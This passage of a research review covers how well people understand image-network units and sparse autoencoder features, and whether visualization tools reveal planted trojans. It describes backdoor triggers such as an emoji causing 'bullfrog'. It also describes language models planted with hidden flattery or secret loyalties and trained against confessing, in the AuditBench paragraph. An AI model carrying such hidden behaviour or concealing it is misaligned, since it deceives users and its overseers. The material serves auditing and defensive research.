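Developers are also applying optimized images to new kinds of network. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) uses them for sparse autoencoder features in a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise in steps. One feature is most active around three of these steps, and the method succeeded at only two of them. At those two, the optimized images clearly showed a human figure, as the dataset exemplars did, but at the third they were plain.

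### Synthetic images inside the network

A clearer picture could still misrepresent how a unit responds to ordinary photographs. The main evidence comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who found that Inception V1's activations for synthetic images did not match its activations for photographs of the same class. They tested ten randomly chosen classes with ten visualizations each, and used only photographs that the network classified correctly. For each pair of images, they calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of activations across a whole layer. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

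The team tested whether synthetic images produce different activations just because they are unusual, using two other collections of photographs, one of which contained no ImageNet classes. Two photographs of the same class from these collections still produced much more similar activations than a synthetic image and a photograph did, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliarity alone therefore does not explain the result, though synthetic images may be much stranger than anything in those collections.

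This check doesn't address one weakness of the measure, which is that it compares activations position by position and so is affected by layout. Photographs tend to have one main object near the centre, while synthetic images often repeat a motif throughout. Two images could therefore contain the same features in different places and still get a low score, especially in early layers, where the grids are largest.

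VITAL might do better on this test because it matches activations in several layers. In the layer before the output of ResNet50, VITAL's images for five dog breeds fell among photographs of the right breed, while images from the 2017 method clustered far from any photograph. But that is a late layer, and the mismatch in Inception V1 was in the first two thirds of the network.

Neither result settles whether people can use an image. The network may process a synthetic image of a peacock abnormally, yet the image can still lead a viewer to the right answer, because the viewer only has to recognize a peacock. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it. They also show that someone who can modify a network can make its visualizations misleading while barely changing how it handles photographs.

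### What a maximum leaves open

The theoretical argument concerns any method that maximizes activation, however good its pictures. Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function f that assigns each possible image an activation between 0 and 1. They assume an ideal visualization, which gives the viewer the exact images with the lowest and highest activations, along with both values:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max).

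The viewer may use any rule D to turn this information into predictions for all other images. One simple rule is to ignore the two images and always predict the midpoint between f_min and f_max, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule D and every unit f, there is a unit f′ with the same visualization for which the largest error is at least

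(f_max − f_min)/2.

The proof uses two simple functions. Suppose an image is a single number between 0 and 1, and each function gives a unit's activation, which is 0 at the left end and 1 at the right. One function stays at 0 until the middle and then climbs steadily to 1. The other climbs immediately, reaches 1 in the middle and stays there. A visualization that shows only the two ends is the same for both. But in the middle, one activation is 0 and the other is 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A second theorem shows that the viewer can't even be sure whether an activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

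Knowing more about the unit helps only if the knowledge is very restrictive:

| What the viewer knows about the unit | What the two extreme images guarantee |
|---|---|
| It belongs to a neural network, trained or not | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It is made of straight pieces, or only ever rises or only ever falls | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It is convex (it curves only upwards) | The largest error can still be a quarter of the range or more |
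| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | Nothing better than the midpoint, unless the limit is less than twice the average slope between the two images |
| It is constant, or a straight line with a single input number | Exact prediction |

### Does the theorem apply in practice?

The theorem describes the worst case and assumes little about trained networks. It treats any function as a trained network if that function would be the best solution for some set of training data, however strange. Real image networks learn from photographs, which rules out many of these functions. The theorem also covers every possible image, nearly all of which look like random noise, and one badly predicted image is enough for a large error. Predicting how a unit responds to photographs requires a much weaker guarantee.

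The human experiments show that the worst case is not typical. In 2020, participants who saw synthetic reference images were right in 82% of trials, most of which tested randomly chosen units. If units whose behavior contradicted people's guesses were as common in trained networks as units whose behavior matched them, the average would have been about 50%. People presumably bring useful assumptions, for example that a unit that responds strongly to one furry texture will respond to similar ones.

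Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction here, since the theorem allows a particular viewer to be right about a particular unit. They argue that this viewer will do worse than chance on some other unit, and can't know in advance which kind of unit they are looking at. The first claim is about possible functions. They leave open whether training often produces such units, and the 2021 study found only one clear case among its 18 units. The second claim has more support, since people's confidence with synthetic references was a poor guide to their accuracy in the 2023 experiments.

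The theorem also can't explain why photographs worked better than synthetic images in the 2020 study. As the team notes, the same reasoning applies to photographs from the dataset, because two units can share their five or ten most activating photographs and still behave differently on the rest. Both kinds of reference image come from the extremes of a unit's range, which may be why accuracy fell with both when participants in the 2023 study judged less extreme photographs.

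If simple functions are easier to predict from their extremes, people should do better on units that behave more simply. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with 84 GoogLeNet units that had human scores from the 2023 study. They ran the optimization from each unit's 20 most activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction between steps. In a perfectly linear unit, the gradient's direction would stay constant. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps had higher human scores (rank correlation −0.36). The relationship weakened when they included later steps, and a second measure, based on how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship (0.02). They call the evidence very preliminary and suggest training networks to be more linear, then testing whether people understand them better.

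## Using visualizations to find planted faults

The experiments described so far asked people to predict how a single unit would respond. But someone checking a network before others rely on it needs to know whether anything is wrong with it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted faults in an image classifier, used nine tools to make pictures of the classifier, and asked 1,000 people to identify the faults from the pictures.

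Casper and colleagues had planted the faults, so they knew the right answers. They write on the test's website that finding such a fault means predicting how the network will treat unfamiliar images, and that the task resembles real debugging. Stephen Casper agreed in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023) that he sees interpretability mainly as a way to find and fix bugs, but accepted that many others value it more for basic discoveries. The two aims need different tests, because a person can spot a fault without understanding how the network produces it, or understand many units well and still miss the fault.

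### Twelve planted triggers

The faults were trojans, also called backdoors. A trojan is a learned association that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when a certain trigger appears. The team took a ResNet-50 and trained it for two more passes through ImageNet, after altering a small share of the images or labels. They planted four trojans of each of three kinds:

- Patch trojans respond to a small picture pasted into a photograph. A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog".
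- Style trojans respond to a texture applied to the whole photograph, such as jaguar fur or wood grain.
- Natural feature trojans respond to an object that happens to be in the photograph. A fork makes the network answer "cicada".

Half of the patch and style trojans worked on only one class. A green star, for example, made the network classify wallets as orangutans. The patch and style triggers succeeded 82% to 100% of the time, and the natural ones 31% to 43%. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, so a standard accuracy test would have given little sign of the trojans.

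### What people recognized

Four of the nine tools were versions of feature visualization. Each showed either the output unit for the affected class or ten hidden units closely tied to it. Each built its images either from waves, as in the 2017 method, or with a small image-generating network (a CPPN).

The other five tools search for something that fools the network when added to a photograph. TABOR reconstructs small triggers, and the adversarial patch method optimizes a patch's pixels directly. Two tools use an image generator to produce patches that look more like real objects, one by adjusting the generator's internal activations and the other by retraining it. SNAFUE starts with a synthetic patch that fools the network, then searches a collection of real image patches for ones the network processes similarly.

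Each participant saw ten pictures per trojan and chose which of eight options the pictures most resembled, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A different group of 100 people saw the pictures from each of the nine tools, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all nine together. The table shows the team's results for single trojans, averaged by kind of trojan.

| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 trojans |
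|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualization, waves, hidden units | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualization, waves, output unit | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualization, CPPN, hidden units | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Feature visualization, CPPN, output unit | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Adjusted generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
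| Retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Feature visualization with waves did no better than guessing. This may be partly because the software sometimes failed on hidden units and produced plain grey squares. The CPPN version did much better on output units, so the poor result doesn't apply to feature visualization in general. Pictures of hidden units helped less than pictures of the output unit. The team thinks this is because a network usually detects a trigger through many units, each of which also responds to irrelevant things.

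The ranking of the better tools is uncertain. Scores with the adjusted generator ranged from 1% for jaguar fur to 99% for the sandwich. The standard deviation between trojans was about 37 points, so a different dozen trojans could easily have moved the generator's average by 20 points. For the fork, the score was 98% with the adjusted generator and 1% with the retrained one.

### How the answer options help

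Choosing from a list is easier than inspecting a network without one. A participant who sees a brown ring only has to notice that "donut" fits better than the other seven options, not come up with "donut" unaided. Participants also know from the list that there is a fault and that its trigger is one of eight things. The team made the search easier still by running the tools on the class that the trojan affected. An inspector who suspected nothing would have had 1,000 classes to look through.

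With some sets of answer options, people can score well even when the pictures are useless. TABOR's pictures looked essentially like random noise, yet 45% of participants picked the right answer for the jellybean texture, the best result for any tool on a style trojan. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise resembled jellybeans more than the other options did. For that question, the success rate without useful information may be far above 12.5%. A control group could have measured how often people choose each option without useful information, by viewing pictures made from the network before the team planted the trojans.

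The same bias can also lower a tool's score. In 26 of the 108 combinations of tool and trojan, five or fewer of the 100 participants chose correctly. If everyone had guessed, that would have happened in about one combination. In these cases the pictures led people towards a wrong option, which is worse for an inspector than an unrecognizable picture.

The team also replaced the participants with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its average confidence in the right answer ranged from 6% to 21% across the tools, so people were clearly better.

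### The 2024 competition

The team then invited others to beat the 49% record in a competition at a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that the winning entry, by Jieun Yun and others, beat it with a further-developed version of the retrained generator. The visualizations still did not reveal style trojans.

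A second challenge had no answer options. The original network contained four more natural feature trojans that the team had kept secret, and entrants could look for the triggers by any means. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organizers' results page, each entrant had one guess per trojan. Two of the five entries named all four triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two named three, and one named only the spoon. In total, 15 of the 20 guesses were correct.

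This is better evidence than a multiple-choice score that the tools can reveal a trigger. But the entrants were researchers using their own methods, and at least two of the methods compared the altered network with an unaltered one. One of these, Angus Nicolson's TextCAVs, lists the words that the altered network is more sensitive to than the unaltered one. *TextCAVs* (2024) presents the result as showing the method's potential for interactive debugging. Using it is quite different from looking at ten fixed pictures, because an inspector can type in a suspicion and measure the network's sensitivity to it.

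### Do the pictures differ at all?

A person can miss a fault because the visualization contains no trace of it or because they don't recognize the trace. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, studied the first possibility without any participants. They collected 24 altered versions of ResNet-50 and 12 normal ones that differed from each other only in the random numbers used in training, then measured whether visualizations of the altered networks looked unusual.

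Their one feature visualization method was the caricature, a synthetic image optimized to activate a whole layer in the same pattern as a given photograph. The other four were heatmap methods. For each photograph, they compared the altered network's picture with the normal networks' pictures using LPIPS, the similarity measure that Klindt and colleagues also used:

A = (average distance from the altered network's picture to the normal ones) / (average distance between the normal ones).

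A value well above 1 means the picture stands out. A method counted as detecting an altered network if the network's average score over 50 photographs was higher than that of every normal network.

| Alteration | Networks | Detected by caricatures | Detected by each heatmap method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 6 | 5 or 6 |
| Training on images with altered textures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
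| Backdoor | 6 | 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Class number printed on some training images | 4 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| One class left out of training | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training images | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the alterations in the first three rows also lowered the network's ordinary accuracy, so an engineer would have noticed them without visualizations. The visualizations missed many of the subtler alterations. For example, none of the five methods detected a network trained without images of backpacks. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that leaving out one class hardly changes what the network learns, because classes share most of their features.

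They also tested whether the pictures stood out most on the photographs that the altered network handled abnormally. Caricatures, which had detected all six backdoored networks, were mostly poor at this. They were made for seven layers of each network, and they separated photographs with the trigger from those without it to an acceptable standard in only 10 of the 42 combinations of network and layer. Someone comparing the caricatures might therefore see that a network was abnormal but not what triggered the abnormal behavior.

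Denain and Steinhardt made their tests easy on purpose, so a failure is more informative than a success. The normal networks were nearly identical, and half of the backdoors came from altering 30% to 50% of the training images. Casper and colleagues altered only one image in 3,000 for each patch or style trojan. Still, LPIPS is only a substitute for a human viewer. It compares whole pictures, while a person might notice a faint digit in one corner. A low score therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that the picture contains nothing useful.

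### Missing and unread information

In the competition, some visualizations lacked the information needed to identify the trigger. Moore and Shriver, who placed second, tried to reconstruct each trigger and had a program describe the result in words. Their caption for the clownfish trigger mentions a clown fish in the water, and their caption for the green star mentions a green star-shaped object. But the caption for jaguar fur describes a dog standing in the grass with a toy, and no reader could identify a jaguar from that. This trojan makes the network wrongly answer "vizsla", a breed of dog, so the method had probably reconstructed the class instead of the trigger. Two other entrants, Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, had the same difficulty when they maximized the output unit, because the ordinary features of the class tended to hide the trojan.

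People can also miss useful pictures when they see them among dozens that point elsewhere. When participants saw only the retrained generator's pictures, 86% recognized the donut. In the group that saw those same pictures along with the other eight tools', 45% did. For the smiley emoji, the score fell from 97% with the best single tool to 70% with all nine. The combined group still had the highest average, because nobody knows in advance which tool will work on which fault, but its lead over the best single tool was not statistically significant.

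More recent tests have mostly used research teams or AI agents instead of lay participants. In a 2025 competition described in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), teams tried to reconstruct triggers hidden in models that forecast measurements over time. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, in language models and had an AI agent investigate 56 models with various tools. Some tools produced accurate evidence that didn't help the agent, because it used the tool too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't turn it into the right hypothesis. Human inspectors could fail in the same ways, though the study didn't test any.

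### Faults nobody planted

Casper and colleagues warn that a planted trojan may be much easier to find than a real bug, because planting tends to create an unusually strong association. They also chose triggers that most people would recognize. The results for natural feature trojans weaken this objection a little. These trojans worked less than half the time, and the team considered them the most realistic kind, but people using the three best tools found them more easily than the other kinds.

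A tool's score on planted faults depends partly on how the experimenters planted them, as *AuditBench* shows. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing the hidden behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. Among models with the milder training against confessing, tools that read or alter a model's internals raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 47% on those trained on documents. They made almost no difference on those trained on conversations (34% with the tools and 33% or 34% without).

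*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with natural faults. The researchers looked for odd behaviour that language models had developed without anyone planting it. One model misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the team renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI agent then had to predict whether such edits would change the model's behaviour. The agent did no better with three tools that had helped to find planted behaviours, including sparse autoencoders, than it did by just reading the conversation.

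Karvonen and colleagues explain that a planted behaviour often shows up inside the model as a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an inspector can look for whatever doesn't belong. A natural error usually has its cause in the conversation. The tools reported both the parameter names and the error, but almost never that one caused the other. The study used AI investigators to inspect language models, so the result applies only indirectly to people looking at pictures. But a trojan trigger is also out of place. A fork in the pictures for "cicada" is immediately suspicious, while a leaf would not be, even if the network relied on it far too much.

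Planting also doesn't guarantee that the experimenters know every right answer. In a 2023 competition on language models, teams received the planted outputs and had to recover the texts that triggered them. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best teams recovered about 16% of these texts, roughly as much as a baseline that sampled similar sentences at random. They also found unintended triggers, which were hard to tell from the planted ones. An answer scored as wrong may therefore point to a real fault that nobody knew about.

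Researchers can find natural faults in image networks too. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a program that identified graffiti as a misleading cue for freight cars and bird feeders as a misleading cue for hummingbirds, in agreement with earlier work. Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE on a network without trojans and found that pasting a cat onto a photograph of an envelope could make the network call it a carton. Experimenters could ask participants to find faults like these, since the effect of adding a cat is easy to measure even though nobody planted the fault.

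## Sparse autoencoder features and a flaw in the forced-choice test

Casper and colleagues suspected that pictures of hidden units revealed few planted faults because a network usually detects a trigger through many units, each of which also responds to other things. Many units are polysemantic in this way. One in GoogLeNet, for example, responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. This may also have lowered scores in the prediction experiments.

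In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues accepted that networks might spread features across many units, but argued that single units couldn't be entirely the wrong thing to study, because participants did better than chance. Later experiments tested these distributed features, and in one of them the team also found that people can beat chance in the forced-choice task without seeing what a unit responds to.

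### How a dictionary separates features

Dictionary methods describe a whole layer's activations as a sum of a few recurring patterns. Researchers call each pattern a direction and the full set a dictionary.

Suppose a layer has two units but represents three things. Cats produce the activations (0.8, 0.6), cars produce (0.8, −0.6) and grass produces (−1, 0). The first unit responds equally to cats and cars, so its top photographs are a confusing mixture of both. A dictionary with one direction for each of the three patterns separates them. To score a cat photograph against a direction, a program multiplies the photograph's two activations by the direction's two numbers and adds the results. The scores are 1 for cats, 0.28 for cars and −0.8 for grass. If the program keeps only the highest score, the cat feature is active and the others are not. This works as long as each photograph contains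 only a few of the things the layer represents.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the patterns from data. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives the equations for a common version, the TopK SAE:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b.

Here x is the list of activations for one patch of an image, and b is a constant offset. The first matrix turns x into a much longer list of feature activations, and TopK sets all but the k largest to zero. The second matrix, whose columns are the directions, rebuilds x from the remaining values. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to make the copy x̂ as close to x as possible. In the largest study described below, x usually had 768 numbers and the SAE had 7,680 features, of which at most 38 could be active at once.

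SAE training rewards reconstructing a network's activations accurately from few features, whether or not people can understand those features. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* tested 27 combinations of network, dataset and type of SAE. The reconstructions captured at least 89% of the variation in the activations. The researchers then had a language model explain features from captions of image patches and predict their activations in other images. The average correlation with the real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the combinations. Captions leave out a lot of visual detail, so the low correlations don't prove that the features were meaningless, but accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee features that are easy to explain.

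Several studies have nevertheless found directions easier to interpret than single units. Klindt and colleagues had already searched convolutional networks for meaningful directions in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features*. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that the principal components of activations in AlexNet, an early image network, were significantly more interpretable than its units. Principal components are the directions in which activations vary most.

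*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* collected blind ratings of units and SAE features. For each layer of a vision transformer, the researchers sampled 640 visualizations and rated each one as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. Both they and 16 people from outside the field rated the SAE features as more interpretable than the units in every layer. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and some of them responded to things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point. But the ratings only measure whether people think they understand a feature, and people can be wrong about that.

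### Single units against dictionary features

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions instead. The first version, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), covered only ResNet50. The March 2026 revision replaced one of the three experiments with a test of VGG16, an older convolutional network. The team recruited 481 people online, of whom 392 passed the checks. Each participant did 40 trials of the forced-choice task, with nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs as references. One group judged single units and the other judged dictionary features.

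The team matched the two conditions carefully. They started with 80 units in ResNet50, nearly the same ones that Zimmermann and colleagues had used. For each unit, they collected the layer's activations for the 300 photographs that activated the unit most, and put them in a table A. They then applied CRAFT, a dictionary method that uses non-negative matrix factorization instead of an SAE:

A ≈ UW, with no negative numbers in U or W.

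W contains ten directions, and U records how strongly each photograph activates each of them. The team kept the direction that was most often the strongest, so each unit was paired with a feature drawn from the same photographs. If the unit responded to cats and cars, the paired feature might respond only to cats.

| Experiment | Participants | Single units | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|
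| ResNet50 | 133 | 78.8% (±1.5) | 83.5% (±1.4) |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 130 | 76.2% (±1.6) | 85.1% (±1.4) |
| VGG16, matched categories | 129 | 77.1% (±1.6) | 81.5% (±1.5) |

People did significantly better with dictionary features in all three experiments. In the second and third, the team addressed a shortcut they had noticed. In one trial, it was hard to say what the strongly activating references had in common, but the weakly activating ones made it obvious that the unit was not a monkey detector. The team therefore picked weakly activating references with the same ImageNet labels as the strongly activating ones, choosing from the 400 photographs that activated each unit or feature least. When too few matched, they used broader categories.

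When the team matched the categories, the advantage of dictionary features grew from about 5 points to 9. It should have shrunk if it had come mainly from this shortcut. But the team looked through the new trials and found that they had only partly removed the shortcut.

The advantage also seemed to grow with depth. Scores for dictionary features correlated with layer depth at 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For single units, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This fits the idea that deeper units respond to more unrelated things. The evidence is weaker for VGG16, where the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance with about 80 units.

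A feature that covers only part of what a unit does should be easier to recognize, so the comparison may seem unfair. Colin and colleagues checked whether the dictionary features were also less important by setting each unit or feature to zero and measuring how much the network's score for the image's class fell. Dictionary features mattered about as much as units in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16, so people did not do better merely because the features were unimportant. Still, a full explanation of the unit would require understanding its other features as well as the cat feature.

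People scored higher on ResNet50 than on VGG16 when they judged dictionary features, but there was no significant difference when they judged single units. The automated Machine Interpretability Score, which rates single units, was slightly higher for VGG16. The team found that the directions in ResNet50 were spread over more units, which may be why single units give a worse picture of that network.

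### Ruling out the wrong answer

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026), Colin and colleagues measured how much people can achieve by elimination alone, as in the monkey example. They used ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, two of the nine networks from the 2023 study.

They kept the task and the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs show little or nothing about what the unit responds to, so people who needed that information to answer should have been right half the time. Instead, 62 participants were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50, and 46 were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials for ViT-B/32. Both results are significantly above 50%.

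In one of the team's example trials, for example, the weakly activating photographs suggest that the unit is not a corn detector. A participant who sees corn in one of the query images can reject that image and pick the other without knowing what the unit does respond to.

The control doesn't prove that elimination accounts for all of the accuracy above 50%. The query images may also contain clues, as they did in the 2021 covering task, and the team did not test people without references. Participants without references stayed close to 50% in the 2020 experiment, but that experiment used GoogLeNet. Whatever the cause, people had an advantage that did not come from the strongly activating images, and it was larger for one network than for the other.

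### What the new baselines change

Zimmermann and colleagues had found scores of about 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtracted the new baselines from these scores and concluded that the ranking reverses. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own. (The paper gives 27, but 80 − 53.6 is 26.4.)

Subtraction ignores how much room is left for improvement. From a baseline of 60%, people can gain at most 40 points, while from 53.6% they can gain 46.4. Chance-corrected accuracy takes this into account:

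ResNet-50: (0.83 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.575

ViT-B/32: (0.80 − 0.536)/(1 − 0.536) ≈ 0.569.

By this measure, the two networks are practically tied. Colin and colleagues do not make this calculation themselves, but it follows from their figures.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in 2023 | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
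| Chance-corrected, assuming a baseline of 50% | 66% | 60% |
| Chance-corrected, with the measured baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |

With the baselines subtracted, the data don't support ranking either network above the other. Colin and colleagues put the margin of error for the 2023 ResNet-50 score at about 2 points, and the new baselines have similar margins. If the ViT-B/32 score does too, the difference between the two networks after subtraction is 3.4 points, with a margin of about 4. The original three-point lead was also about as large as its margin. The data better support the conclusion that scores from different networks aren't directly comparable unless experimenters measure a baseline for each.

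The correction lowers the estimated share of ResNet-50 trials in which participants knew the answer only from 66%, using the old baseline of 50%, to 57.5%, using the measured one. It is also debatable whether using the weakly activating images should count as cheating, since they are part of the explanation and knowing what a unit does not respond to is knowledge about the unit. But researchers usually want such images to show what a unit detects, and someone who knows only that it isn't a corn detector can't say what it detects.

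The same problem affects the comparison of units with dictionary features, which also used weakly activating references. The two baselines in the control differ by more than 6 points, while dictionary features had an advantage of 4 to 9 points. If elimination was easier with dictionary features than with units, part of that advantage may be an artefact. Matching the categories makes this less likely, but the team did not measure separate baselines for units and dictionary features.

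This flaw casts less doubt on the 2020 finding that photographs work better than synthetic images. Some participants in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment reported working by elimination, so the second experiment varied how the references were presented. Participants still did better with photographs in the two presentations without weakly activating references. The 2021 covering task also used only strongly activating references.

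The flaw may still have exaggerated the gap in the fuller presentations. With synthetic references, the weakly activating images are synthetic too, and people probably find it harder to match a photograph of corn to a synthetic image of corn than to another photograph. If so, elimination would have helped people more when they saw natural references.

### Pointing at a feature and describing it

In their main study, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. They recruited about 440 people on Prolific and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the checks. Each trial explained one SAE feature with a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and nine heatmaps that showed where in each photograph the feature was active. Some participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected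 the feature to appear. Others described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

To score a click, the program makes a heatmap of the new photograph and calculates p, the share of its pixels that are no hotter than the one the participant clicked. It compares p with m, the corresponding share for a pixel of average heat:

s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise.

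The coldest pixel scores close to 0, a pixel of average heat scores 0.5 and the hottest scores 1. Suppose a feature is active only in a small spot, so that 80% of the pixels are no hotter than average and m is 0.8. A click on a pixel hotter than 95% of the image scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2, or about 0.88, and a click on one hotter than 60% scores 0.5 × 0.6/0.8, or about 0.38.

The team describes 0.5 as chance, but someone who clicks anywhere with equal probability has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.5m. That equals 0.5 only when m is 0.5, and for the small spot it is 0.35. Random clicks therefore score lower on features with small, concentrated activations than on features with widespread ones.

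A more serious concern is that people tend to look at the main object, so they rarely click at random. In the 2021 covering task, a rule that kept the main object visible did about as well as the participants. The features in this study were among the most important to a network's classification of a photograph, so many probably lie on the main object. The team warned participants that the feature might be elsewhere, but reports no control in which people clicked without an explanation. The new task therefore lacks the kind of baseline that exposed the problem with the old one.

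The heatmaps used for scoring are also only estimates of where a feature is active. When the team rescored the same clicks with a second heatmap method, all six networks scored 6 to 14 points lower, but their ranking stayed broadly the same.

The program scored descriptions in two ways. For plausibility, it cut a small square around the most active spot in each of the nine photographs and used CLIP to measure how well the description matched those squares. In one example, "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.29 and "stingray" scored 0.26, so naming the relevant part of an object can earn a higher score. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature averaged 0.19. For agreement, the program measured how similar in meaning different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

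Neither score measures how well the description fits the network. A description can match the photographs but miss what the feature responds to, as "baseball" would for a feature that responds to stripes. The researchers acknowledge that CLIP is an imperfect judge, but say they had no reliable way to check a free-form description against the networks they studied.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* made this check on a much smaller scale. In its user study, 16 people wrote down what they thought two SAE features responded to, then predicted how active each feature would be in different parts of new photographs. Most correctly named branches for one feature and water for the other, but the correlation between their predictions and the real activations averaged only 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. The language model's predictions, based on captions, reached correlations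 of 0.66 and 0.88. Two features are too few for general conclusions, but in this case naming a feature correctly did not make people's predictions accurate.

### Results for six networks

All six networks were vision transformers. Two were supervised, meaning they learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, large general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks. Of these, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text.

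To compare similar features across networks, Colin and colleagues chose 559 photographs from different categories and picked the three features that mattered most to each network's classification of each photograph. Some features were picked for more than one photograph, so this gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per network. The team had found in a pilot study that testing many features a few times gave more stable averages than testing a few features many times.

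| Network | Training | Location score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

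(Location scores are s × 100.)

All four foundation models scored significantly lower than ViT-B, the supervised network of the same size. The smaller supervised network scored barely higher than CLIP and DINOv3 in the location task. The two tasks ranked the networks similarly, although one involved clicking and the other writing, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one way of scoring.

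The team concluded that a network's interpretability has little to do with its performance. Six networks are too few to show this, because a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. Interpretability's correlations with accuracy on ImageNet and with accuracy at dividing an image into labelled regions were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, so a moderate trade-off between performance and interpretability is still possible.

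Scores were higher for networks whose features were active in small areas. The team measured this with the Hoyer index, which is 0 when a heatmap is uniform and 1 when all the heat is in one pixel. The index had a correlation of 0.91 with the location score and 0.99 with plausibility. Compact features are easier to point at or name than diffuse ones, where people have to guess what the active areas have in common. DINOv3, whose training encourages compact features, scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2 in the location task. However, the measurements are not fully independent, because the team used the same heatmap method to calculate the index, score the clicks and produce the squares that CLIP compared with the descriptions.

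Networks also scored higher if they grouped images into broad categories as people do, for example by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. Agreement with people on finer distinctions, such as between two butterfly species, made no clear difference. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports the same pattern for the location task.

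All these results depend on the SAEs as well as the networks. The team trained a second SAE for each network from a different random starting point and checked which features reappeared. About 84% of the features reappeared for DINOv2, but only about half did for CLIP and DINOv3, so many of the features that participants studied were partly a product of one training run. When the team counted only the features that reappeared, the location scores changed by at most 3.3 points and both supervised networks stayed ahead.

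### Confidence and accuracy

People were most confident about DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68, but it had the lowest location score, the lowest agreement and the second-lowest plausibility. Colin and colleagues conclude that a network can feel easier to interpret than it is. They note that other researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a good example of interpretability.

The average confidence ratings differed by only 0.3 points on a five-point scale, so DINOv2's first place means little by itself. More importantly, people were about equally confident about all six networks, while the location scores ranged from 71 to 86. Someone browsing features from two of these networks could understand one much less well than the other and still feel about as confident about both.

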